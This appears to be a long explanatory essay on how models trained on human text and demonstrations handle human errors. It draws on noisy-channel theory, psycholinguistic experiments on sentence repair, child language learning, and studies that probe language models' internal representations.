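# Do models trained to imitate people copy human errors or recover what was intended?

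## What is an error, and what is an intended target?

Imitation learning methods are machine-learning methods that train a model on records of what people wrote, did or chose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue billions of words of human text. Robots can learn from recordings of human operators, and developers tune chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An imitation-trained model is any model trained on human output in one of these ways, and a demonstrator is the person or system whose output it imitates.

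The people a model is trained to imitate make errors, and the training data includes those errors. The model might repeat them, or it might infer what the person meant to do, the intended target, as a reader does with a garbled sentence. Both happen, depending on the kind of error and on what one asks the model to do.

Suppose a food blogger posts a bread recipe that calls for "two cups of slat". Almost any cook will read "salt", but a simple spellchecker will miss the typo because "slat" is a word. The amount is also wrong, which no spellchecker looks for. The recipe needs about two teaspoons of salt, and two cups would ruin the loaf, but the blogger may sincerely believe that two cups is correct.

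### Learning to predict what people write

A language model takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

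Training compares this forecast with the word the writer put next. Jurafsky and Martin define the penalty, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the observed word slightly more probable, and moves on to the next word.

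In the blogger's post, the observed word is "slat", so the loss at that point depends only on the probability the model gave "slat". The loss is 6.9 if that probability was one in a thousand and 13.8 if it was one in a million. What the blogger meant does not enter the formula. The training text also contains many recipes that spell "salt" correctly, and training on these raises the probability of "salt". Over enough text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the rates at which people write each word in that context, including typos.

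The same method works for actions. In behaviour cloning, a model trains on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. Jurafsky and Martin describe language-model agents, which can search the web or run programs, as doing ordinary token prediction with actions added to the list of possible tokens.

To produce text, the software draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. If the model gives "slat" a probability of 1%, an unadjusted draw will produce it about once in a hundred times. Most systems first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature (T). Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the software rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1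 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word.

Lowering the temperature makes a model favour the most common answer, which helps only when that answer is right. If a model gives "salt" a probability of 0.99 and the typo "slat" 0.01 at temperature 1, the typo's probability falls to about one in 10,000 at 0.5. But suppose 60% of recipe writers give the same wrong baking time and 40% give the right one. A model that has learned those rates will output the wrong time 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

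Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible piece of text and no help at all. Developers therefore add further stages:

- Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses.
- A reward is a number that scores an output; training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.
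- In training on human feedback, people compare responses and the model learns to favour the kind they chose, often by way of a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs as the raters would.

### Working back to the target

Reading "slat" as "salt" means combining what writers are likely to mean with how they are likely to go wrong. The prior is the probability of each intended target before anyone looks at the typed word. The error model gives the likelihood, which is the probability that a writer with a given target would type what the blogger typed. Multiplying the two for each candidate and dividing by the sum of these products gives the posterior, the probability of each target given the typed word. This calculation is the core of the noisy-channel model, in which a message may be corrupted on its way to a receiver who must infer the original.

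Here is the sum for "two cups of slat", with invented but reasonable numbers.

| Intended word | Prior | Chance of typing "slat" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.5 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000000005 | 0.5% |
| salt | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 91% |
| slat | 0.00000001 | 0.95 | 0.0000000095 | 9% |

Before seeing the typed word, "flour" is 500 times as likely as "salt". But hardly anyone who means "flour" types "slat", whereas swapping two neighbouring letters is a common typing error, so "salt" is the more likely intended word. In a furniture manual, after "replace the broken", the prior for "slat" would be many thousands of times higher than the prior for "salt", so the same calculation would leave "slat" unchanged.

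The quality of the prior matters a great deal. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the typo "acress" appears in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose", so the writer meant "actress". With a prior based only on how often each word occurs in English, "across" scores higher than "actress" by 2.8 to 2.7, and the correction is wrong. A prior that takes the neighbouring words into account favours "actress" by 210 to 1. Typos that happen to be real words are also common, making up between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors in studies that Jurafsky and Martin cite. Correctors can also over-correct, replacing a correct word with a more expected one. Those that apply the basic calculation to every word tend to overwrite rare words and names, so more careful systems make a change only when the alternative scores higher by a set margin.

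The table also shows that the training loss depends only loosely on intentions. The product column adds up to the overall probability of seeing "slat", roughly one in nine million. The loss at that word measures only this total, not how it divides between people who meant salt and people who meant slat. The division can still help with predicting later words, since a blogger who meant salt will probably go on to write about kneading rather than sawing. Training therefore favors working out the target to some extent, but only indirectly, through these later predictions.

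### Slips, sincere mistakes and choices people would take back

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents to see how slips arise. In one of his examples, a driver sets out for the fish store, which is on nearly the same route as home, misses the turn and arrives home without fish. Norman deliberately left out errors in choosing goals and making decisions. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) draws a similar boundary for written language, treating an error as a fault in turning an intended message into a string of words.

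In a sincere mistake, a person does what they meant to do, but what they meant is false or bad for their purpose. The psychologist James Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the standard dose, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake. The prescription may look equally ordinary in either case. Likewise, the blogger's "two cups" could be a slip for "two teaspoons" or a firm belief, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

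Inferring what a writer intended corrects slips but preserves errors the writer sincerely believes. A model that inferred the blogger's intent perfectly would change "slat" to "salt". But if the blogger believed two cups of salt was correct, the model would still write two cups, because that is what the blogger meant.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high probability in a language model's training text. One example is the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. People who write this mean what they say, so a model that learns to predict them has no slip to correct. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) points out that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from describing the world accurately.

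A model could avoid this problem by aiming at a different target. The blogger intended a word, "salt", and an amount, two cups, but also an edible loaf. A model that aimed for the edible loaf and knew something about baking could correct the amount as well. To do this, it would need to know much more, including what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and how to achieve it. The blogger also may not welcome the correction, particularly if the recipe was for modelling dough, which normally contains a lot of salt.

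People can also act against their own preferences without a slip of the hand or a false belief. For example, a cook who wants to eat less salt, and knows how much is in the pot, may add another pinch anyway. Anyone who infers the cook's preferences from this behaviour will wrongly conclude that the cook wants more salt.

All of these can appear in ratings. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two answers, adapted from a published human preference dataset, to the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen one falsely claims that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are "called 'smoothies'". The training data records the rater's choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have clicked on the wrong answer, believed the claim, or liked the longer reply despite wanting a true one. Or the rater may have made no error and picked the less bad of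 two poor answers, which is all that the task required.

Errors also differ in whether people make them in the same direction. A random error varies unpredictably from one person or occasion to the next. A systematic error is one that many people share or that follows a learnable rule. Reason's chapter argues that errors in general, including slips, take recurrent, predictable forms. For example, after a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, the vast majority of people asked what the white of an egg is called will mistakenly reply "yolk". Mistaken beliefs can also produce random errors, since ten cooks who half-remember a recipe may give ten different wrong amounts. For a model trained on many people, the direction of the errors can matter more than their cause, because the right answer is still the most common one when errors are scattered, but may not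 be when they are shared.

### What a model represents, predicts and outputs

Whether a model "copies" the blogger's error involves three separate questions: whether anything inside the model represents the target, "salt"; what probability the model gives to a person typing "slat" here; and which word the model prints. The answers can differ without any malfunction. A model might represent "salt", correctly give "slat" a small probability, and still print "slat" because the user asked for an exact transcript. If asked to tidy up the post, the same model should print "salt".

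These levels can also differ by accident. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning made the rest invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and tested it on forms of argument it had not seen. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

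The model's own probabilities lay in between. YES always scored higher than NO, but it usually did so by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and that margin ranked the pairs correctly about 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information had reached the model's forecast of its next word and disappeared only at the final choice. (After fine-tuning, such a forecast no longer tells us simply what people would write, so this is only a rough stand-in for the question about prediction.)

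Other work suggests that more of the loss occurs earlier, before the model's output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Scores from a probe beat the best scores from output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

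It is unclear how much of that gap is real hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free-form answers, a simple classifier using ten visible features of the text can match or beat a probe, so the probe's success may not depend on information hidden inside the model. In their own logic test, designed to rule out such visible cues, the probe's advantage over the model's probabilities shrank to almost nothing in an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe can also detect information that the rest of the network never uses. Still, a badly placed cut-off does not easily explain why a model would rank an answer first but never output it.

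A model can fail to use information it has even where the failure would do harm. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model separated hazardous from harmless physician-written medical cases with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper presents this as a 53-point gap between knowing and acting, but the two percentages measure different things. A model can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards if it flags too few cases. The harm to patients is the same whether the model fails to use the information it has or flags too few cases, but the two problems may need different fixes.

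## How do people deal with errors in the language they read, hear and learn from?

The calculation that turns "slat" into "salt" comes from engineering. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, laid its foundations in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). About sixty years later, psychologists and linguists began using the same idea to explain how people read and listen. They have since tested it in several languages and now know fairly well which errors people repair.

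### Repairing whole sentences

Earlier theories of reading mostly assumed that readers identify each word with certainty before working out how the words fit together. *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input* (Levy, 2008) instead describes a reader who is never quite sure which words were on the page and can use later words to reconsider earlier ones. The reader keeps considering many similar sentences, and the chance of one turning into another falls steeply with the number of letters that would have to change.

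Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, gave the theory the form that most later work uses:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is the prior times the error model, as in the "slat" table, but the prior now covers whole sentences. It includes what people tend to talk about and which constructions they tend to use.

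A standard example is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, this means that the candle receives the daughter. A more sensible reading is that the speaker meant "gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped the "to". If people are 1,000 times as likely to mean the sensible thing, but drop the "to" only once in 1,000 times when they do, the sensible reading scores 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The literal reading scores about 1 × 1 = 1, because a speaker who means it will nearly always say it correctly. The two readings are then about equally likely.

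If the repair takes two such edits, the sensible reading scores only 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.001, and its probability falls to about 0.1%. The literal meaning is as implausible as before, but the error needed to produce it from the sensible sentence is now too unlikely.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested whether people repair implausible sentences by showing them sentences online, each with a yes-or-no question such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Answering "yes" to that question meant a person had repaired the sentence, while "no" meant they had read it literally. On the researchers' account, "The ball kicked the girl" needs two extra words to make sense ("The ball was kicked by the girl"). People took such sentences literally 98.6% of the time, and implausible passives like "The girl was kicked by the ball" 96.8% of the time. When adding or removing one small word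 would fix the sentence, people inferred the sensible meaning in roughly 30% to 50% of cases.

People were also more willing to restore a missing word than to ignore an extra one. They repaired "The businessman benefited the tax law", which lacks a "from", more often than "The tax law benefited from the businessman", which has an extra "from". According to the theory, this is because any particular insertion is less likely than any particular deletion. A speaker who drops a word can only drop one of the few in the sentence, while an added word could be any word in the language.

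People also made more repairs when the other sentences in the experiment were full of typos and missing words. They made fewer when more of the other sentences were nonsense, as expected, since the prior against odd meanings should be weaker where such meanings are common. In the candle example, cutting the prior odds from 1,000 to 100 lowers the probability of the sensible reading from 50% to 9%.

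### Which errors do readers expect?

The 2013 error model had only two operations, adding a word and removing one. "The package fell from the floor to the table" makes sense if "from" and "to" are swapped, but the swap takes four additions and removals, so the model predicts that hardly anyone will read the sentence that way. Poppels and Levy (2016), in *Structure-sensitive Noise Inference*, found that many people did. Readers evidently treat a swap as a single error, of the sort speakers really make.

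That left a puzzle, since people almost never repair "The ball kicked the girl", though swapping its two nouns would also fix it. One suggestion was that speakers rarely swap words across a main verb, perhaps because they would notice themselves saying "the ball kicked". *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Mandarin, where both nouns of a passive sentence come before the verb. As the suggestion predicts, readers took implausible passives literally less often than implausible active sentences (57.6% versus 64.3% of the time). The difference was smaller for spoken sentences (74.9% versus 79.6%) and could have been chance.

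Both pairs of figures are far below the English ones. Mandarin speakers pay close attention to which noun is a living thing, and this may make them quicker to reject the literal reading that the bowl broke Grandma. Mandarin readers also showed no preference for restoring missing words over ignoring surplus ones. But the test was poor, because some speakers found the supposedly faulty sentences normal.

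Findings about swaps are different in German. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) tested sentences in which different words for "the", *der* and *den*, mark the subject and object. A German sentence can put the object first, so "Den Gärtner goss der Salat" means that the lettuce watered the gardener. Swapping *der* and *den* makes it mean that the gardener watered the lettuce. In the first experiment, with 48 people, accuracy on such sentences was about 26 percentage points below the 99.2% that people scored on ordinary ones. It made no clear difference whether a main verb stood between the nouns. People hardly ever misunderstood implausible sentences that put the subject first.

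Bader and Meng's explanation is that the swap gives an object-first sentence both a sensible meaning and the subject-first order, which is nearly seven times as common in German text. In a subject-first sentence, the same swap produces a sensible meaning but a rarer order. On this evidence, the rule about main verbs looks doubtful, at least outside Mandarin, and the frequency of the resulting sentence seems to matter a lot.

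Readers also update their sense of which errors are likely as they read. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018) had people correct sentences that contained one kind of error or another. After a series of sentences with missing or extra words, people more often corrected later sentences by adding a word, and less often by swapping two words.

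A speaker's accent can have a similar effect. Raising the assumed error rate should matter most where the two readings are close. Doubling the chance of a dropped "to" raises the probability of the sensible reading in the candle example from 50% to 67%. Where the repair needs two edits, doubling the chance of each raises that probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, a change too small for this kind of experiment to detect. *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* (Gibson, Tan and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern among 840 listeners, using implausible sentences that two speakers recorded both with and without a strong foreign accent. Listeners made more repairs with the accent when one small word was at issue, but the accent made no reliable difference for "The ball kicked the girl", which needs two edits. Repair rates for the one-word cases ranged from 12.9% for surplus-word sentences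 without an accent to 64.2% for missing-"to" sentences with one. Mishearing does not explain this, because other people who wrote down what they heard wrongly added or dropped the small word in under 6% of cases.

Eye movements provide evidence that doesn't rely on readers' answers to questions. About 10% to 15% of eye movements in reading go backwards, which would be pointless if readers were certain of what they had already read. In *Eye movement evidence that readers maintain and act on uncertainty about past linguistic input*, Levy, Bicknell and colleagues (2009) used sentences like "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee". This is grammatical (someone tossed the player a frisbee), but it would be much easier to read if "at" were "as" or "and". When readers reached "tossed", they slowed down and looked back more than when the sentence had "toward" instead of "at", because "toward"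 doesn't look like either of those words. They seem to have kept a little doubt about "at" and acted on it.

### Are those expectations accurate?

These results mostly show whether repairs are more or less common under one condition than another. A theory with an adjustable prior and adjustable error rates can fit much of that pattern. A stricter test is whether the error rates readers assume match the rates at which people make errors. This is difficult to test because most specific kinds of error are too rare to count.

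Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, studied a fairly common kind of error, a verb that disagrees with its subject, as in "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". The writer may have meant one gift and written "are" instead of "is", or meant several gifts and left the "s" off "gift".

Under the prior, several gifts are slightly more likely than one, since several kids usually get more than one. Under the error model, a wrong verb is more likely than a wrong noun, since people get the verb wrong more often. If, to invent some numbers, "gifts" were 1.5 times as likely as "gift" under the prior, and a verb slip were three times as likely as a noun slip, readers should change the verb twice as often as the noun. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade from wool and silk", the prior and the error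 model both point to a wrong verb, since one rug often lies under several chairs and verb slips are more common.

Qian and Levy asked 99 people to correct such sentences while keeping to what the writer meant. They repeated the study with 120 more, who could also tick a box for "no edit is needed". Each of the 56 sentences had four versions, with different combinations of singular and plural nouns. A separate group rated how likely someone was to say each error-free version, and these ratings served as the prior. From this prior and the corrections, Qian and Levy could then infer what error rates readers were assuming.

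For comparison they reanalysed earlier laboratory experiments in which people finished sentences or described scenes aloud. The speakers' errors depended heavily on the nouns, as these overall rates from three experiments show:

| What the speaker meant to say | Agreement errors |
|---|---|
| The gift for the kid is… | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| The gift for the kids is… | 7.6% to 24.6% |
| The gifts for the kid are… | 1.5% to 22.2% |
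| The gifts for the kids are… | 2.4% to 5.9% |

The readers' assumptions about errors closely matched the errors speakers made. In both, the verb was the word most likely to be wrong, the second noun was rarely wrong, and the first noun was most likely to be wrong when the speaker meant both nouns to be plural. Models that ignored either the prior or the error rates predicted people's corrections less well. A model that assumed the same error rates for every sentence also did worse, even when Qian and Levy tested it on held-out sentences.

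This counts against an older idea that readers prefer the smallest error that explains what they see. Losing the "s" from "gifts" changes one letter, while turning "is" into "are" replaces a whole word. A reader who went by size would therefore blame the noun at least as readily as the verb, but people mostly blamed the verb and were right to do so.

In one case, when both nouns were singular, the errors readers assumed did not match the errors speakers actually made. Speakers make errors in that case less than 1% of the time, so readers get few chances to learn what those errors look like.

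"Finely calibrated" needs qualification. Qian and Levy compared how often an agreement error, once made, is in the verb rather than the noun. That does not show whether readers know how often errors happen. The evidence about the prior, or what readers expect a sentence to say, is weaker. To fit people's corrections, Qian and Levy had to raise the rated probabilities to the power of about 4.1 (a temperature of about 0.24), whereas an ideal reader with a perfectly measured prior would need a power of 1. When they took the prior from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the power was 0.56. Readers may rely too much on their expectations, or slider ratings from 14 people may be a crude measure of those expectations. I put less weight on the second explanation than I otherwise would because the two estimates use such different sources.

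How readers acquire their error model is an open question. They may learn it from the errors they meet, or they may mentally simulate something like their own speech production and see where it tends to fail.

### Repair while reading, or when answering?

People's answers to questions about a sentence can differ from how they understood it. Bader and Meng showed this by asking 36 people a yes-or-no question about each implausible sentence, then having them rewrite the sentence so that it made sense. For subject-first sentences like "the ball kicked the girl", people mostly gave the literal answer, but they swapped the nouns 78% of the time when rewriting. For passives, they swapped the nouns 80% of the time.

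These people could find the repair but had not used it a moment earlier. Bader and Meng think that the error model stays the same across the two tasks but the prior changes. Participants may suppose that the researchers wrote the odd sentence on purpose, which makes its literal meaning more probable. Once participants are told the sentence is faulty, they only have to choose a repair. If this is right, experiments with yes-or-no questions probably understate how often people repair sentences in ordinary life, where nobody is writing odd sentences to test them.

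In earlier work, Bader and Meng have argued, more radically, that many apparent misreadings are errors of memory. On this view, people understand "The dog was bitten by the man" correctly but make mistakes afterwards, when the task makes them recall who did what. In support, Bader and Meng point out that people make errors even on plausible passives when they have to name the doer or the victim, but not when they answer yes-or-no questions.

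Brain recordings suggest that readers' errors don't arise only when they answer a question about the sentence. In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky recorded 159 people reading German sentences, some of which described a surfer attacking a shark. When readers later answered correctly, the critical word had produced a larger P600, a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence, than it did when a shark attacked a surfer. When they answered wrongly, the response was similar for both kinds of sentence. If the error arose only at the question, the response several seconds earlier should not differ between right and wrong answers. The evidence for the larger response was strong (a Bayes factor of 24), but the evidence for its absence on the wrong answers was only about three to one.

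This is also a problem for the noisy-channel theory. Readers who noticed the oddity and corrected it should show signs of extra effort, but these readers seem not to have noticed it.

### "Good enough" reading and the cost of repair

The rival "good enough" account is based on that kind of inattention. In this account, readers save effort by skipping some of the grammar and settling for a meaning that fits the words and what usually happens. They understand that the daughter received the candle without noticing that a "to" is missing.

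In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) tried to distinguish repairing an error from missing it by asking 356 people whether they understood each sentence and whether it was correct. Understanding a sentence but calling it incorrect suggests a repair, while calling it correct suggests that the reader missed the error. In Paape's statistical model of the answers and response times, both processes compete within the same person, along with a third, strictly literal one, and traits such as pedantry and charity affect the balance. The method assumes that people know when they have made a repair, since an unconscious repair would look the same as careless reading.

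Nearly everyone misreads certain sentences. In 1979 Peter Wason and Shuli Reich discussed "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which most people take as good advice about head injuries. "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban even the smallest missile. By the same grammar, the head injury sentence means that we should ignore even the most trivial head injury, and it implies that we should of course ignore serious ones. People understand the sensible message instead because it is so much more likely.

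"More students have been to Russia than I have" fails in another way. It sounds fine until one asks what it compares. The first half calls for a comparison between two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't give a second number. Readers may be thinking of how many times the students and the speaker have each been, but many feel that they have understood the sentence without having a definite meaning in mind, and in those cases there is no meaning to recover.

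Readers can even over-correct, "repairing" a sentence that has nothing wrong with it. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people say that the man hunted the deer and that the deer ran into the woods. The grammar allows only the second. Levy pointed out that one extra word, as in "the deer it ran", would allow both, so a reader who allows for dropped words might well conclude both. The good-enough explanation is that readers form a first impression and never fully discard it.

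Better calibration would not prevent every misreading. If a strange sentence is 90% likely to be a slip, a reader who always repairs such sentences will misread one speaker in ten, and those will be the speakers who meant to say something strange. The listeners who made allowances for a foreign accent were being generous, but those allowances also make it harder for a foreign speaker to convey a surprising fact.

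### Making do with 64 guesses

Taken literally, the theory requires readers to weigh every sentence a speaker might have meant, which nobody could do. In *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, Clark, Vigly and colleagues (2025) built a program that keeps only 64 guesses at a time about what the speaker has meant so far and where the errors were. GPT-2 supplies the prior, and a separate, hand-written error model allows for missing words, extra words, and wrong words that resemble the right one in spelling, meaning or grammatical form.

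The program takes one word at a time, scores each guess by how well it explains the new word, and replaces weak guesses with copies of stronger ones. It can discard the right guess too early. In "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic", nothing suggests that "fires" should be "tires" until the word "pumped". So the program also goes back occasionally, tries a different guess about an earlier word, and tends to keep the change if the sentence then makes more sense.

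The program reproduces several human patterns. It repairs missing words more readily than surplus ones, although Clark and colleagues gave both errors the same starting probability. When a sentence describes a storyteller who turns any incident into "an amusing antidote", the program tends to infer an error. It mostly treats "an amusing hearse" as intended, because no small slip would turn "anecdote" into "hearse". On some of Qian and Levy's sentences, its preference for changing the verb correlated with people's at 0.48. Two halves of the human data correlate at 0.83, so the program fails to capture much of what guides people. It had no training on faulty sentences, and it cannot handle swaps.

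In the program, GPT-2 only estimates how likely each candidate sentence is. The error model and the search do the rest of the repair.

### From understanding to learning

Someone imitating speech, unlike someone who only has to understand it, could in principle recognize an error and copy it anyway. William Marslen-Wilson and Alan Welsh (1978), in *Processing interactions and lexical access during word recognition in continuous speech*, studied people "shadowing" speech, that is, repeating it aloud as they heard it. Some of the words were deliberately mispronounced. Although the task was to copy, about half the time the shadowers fluently said the proper word instead. They did this most when the change was small, came late in the word, and affected a word that was predictable from context. They were more likely to repeat the error as they had heard it when the change was larger and the word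 less predictable.

Unlike shadowers, who already know the words, a child learning a first language has to learn the right forms from speech that also contains wrong ones. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, followed a deaf boy they called Simon, whose only models for American Sign Language were his parents, who were also deaf and had learned to sign in their teens. His parents got the parts of verbs that express motion right roughly 70% of the time. At seven, Simon got them right close to 90% of the time, about as often as children whose parents had signed from birth. He did less well on handshapes, where his parents were less consistent.

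Simon is only one child, but his case suggests how a learner can do better than a teacher. His parents' errors were scattered, so he avoided most of them by using the most common form nearly all the time, without anyone telling him which forms were wrong.

Carla Hudson Kam and Newport tested this idea with invented languages. In *Regularizing unpredictable variation* (2005), a small word similar to "the" appeared with nouns only some of the time, following no rule. Adults who heard it with 45%, 60% or 75% of nouns used it at about those rates. Children aged about five to seven, who heard it with 60% of nouns, tended to settle on a rule. The adults' output was like sampling from a language model at a temperature of 1, while the children's was like sampling at a lower temperature.

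The children did not all choose the majority form. Some used the little word every time, while others never used it or made up their own pattern. So children can make a language regular without recovering what was intended. Simon's regular version happened to be correct because his parents' most common forms were correct.

Adults can regularise too, if the variation is scattered enough. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport kept the main word at 60% and divided the other 40% among a growing number of alternatives. With two alternatives, at 20% each, adults stayed fairly close to what they had heard. With sixteen, at 2.5% each, they used the main word much more often than they had heard it. Errors scattered across many forms are easier to discard than the same number concentrated on one or two, perhaps because each form is harder to remember.

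With actions, a learner can also look at what the other person is trying to achieve. In *Understanding the intentions of others*, Andrew Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell while one hand kept slipping off. The infants never saw the dumbbell come apart. When they were given the toys, they completed the intended actions about 80% of the time, as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants might pull on a toy like that anyway, so Meltzoff also showed some of them a mechanical device making the same slipping movements. About 10% of infants pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the device, compared with 60% after watching a person try. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that the infants were completing an attempt, and not just working out what the toy could do.

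Older children will nevertheless copy steps that achieve nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier blocked the way, and then used a second hole to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they tended to skip the first. The children poked the top hole in both cases.

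A learner who follows the demonstrator's intentions will correct a failed action, as the infants did, and keep a useless one, as the preschoolers did. The adult with the dumbbell was visibly failing, while the adult with the stick poked the top hole on purpose. The chimpanzees seem to have been after the reward, so they dropped whatever they could see did not help. Their approach works better on a transparent box. But the workings of most human tools and customs are hidden, and a child who left out every step without an obvious purpose would leave out many that matter.

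## What does learning to predict human text teach a model about errors?

Simon, the deaf boy who signed more accurately than his parents, almost always used whichever form they used most often. A language model that similarly put all its probability on the most common word would do badly in training. To get a low loss, a model has to learn how often people make errors as well as what they usually write.

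### Why the best forecast includes the errors

Suppose that at a certain point in a recipe, 99% of writers type "salt" and 1% type "slat". If a model gives "salt" a probability of q and "slat" the remaining 1 − q, its average loss there is

−0.99 ln(q) − 0.01 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.127 when q, the model's probability for "salt", is 0.9, 0.056 when q is 0.99 and 0.070 when q is 0.999. A higher q lowers the loss slightly on most recipes but raises it steeply on the few with the typo. The slope of the loss curve, −0.99/q + 0.01/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.99, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability for "salt" equals the rate at which people type it.

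The same holds for any number of possible words. The average loss is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of what people write, which measures how unpredictable their word choice is in that context. No model can reduce it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the rates at which people use each word. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities match those rates exactly.

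An ideal predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would make typos and repeat popular myths as often as people do. Real models only approach this ideal, and developers deliberately move them away from it through fine-tuning.

### Why a good forecast needs the intended message

A model can learn the rate of a common typo by counting, but most faulty sentences are too rare for that. To forecast errors it has never met, it needs some regularity, and a useful one is that errors usually land close to something correct. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Jennifer Hu, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues express this as a formula:

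P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is a string of words, m is a message someone might want to express, and g records whether they put it into words correctly. The Σ adds up the results for every message, both with and without an error. The terms come from noisy-channel theory, but here they are used to predict what people will write.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, and that each additional error makes a string less likely by a roughly constant factor. If writers make an error 1% of the time, and there are ten equally likely ways to do so, any particular one-error version of a sentence is 1,000 times less likely than the correct version, and any particular two-error version is a million times less likely.

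Their example uses the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are correct: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People on Earth write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose the ratio is 2,000 to 1, and they drop the "s" from the verb one time in 1,000. Then "The moon emerge" has a relative frequency of 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, compared with about 1 for "The moons emerge", so the faulty sentence should be about twice as likely as the correct one.

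GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although on average it gives the three correct strings a higher probability. A model can therefore rank a faulty sentence above a correct one even if it has learned the grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. People are almost certainly more likely to write "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusted to fit into the keyhole.

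Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the formula and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Most were minimal pairs, in which one sentence is correct and the other expresses much the same message with an error. Because the two share a message, their probabilities should rise and fall together. They did in both languages, though less closely when the sentences differed more in meaning.

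The formula also predicts that the difference between a model's log-probabilities for the two sentences should correlate with the difference between people's ratings of how acceptable they sound. This held in both languages. The formula predicts a weaker correlation as the sentences' meanings diverge, but this held only in English.

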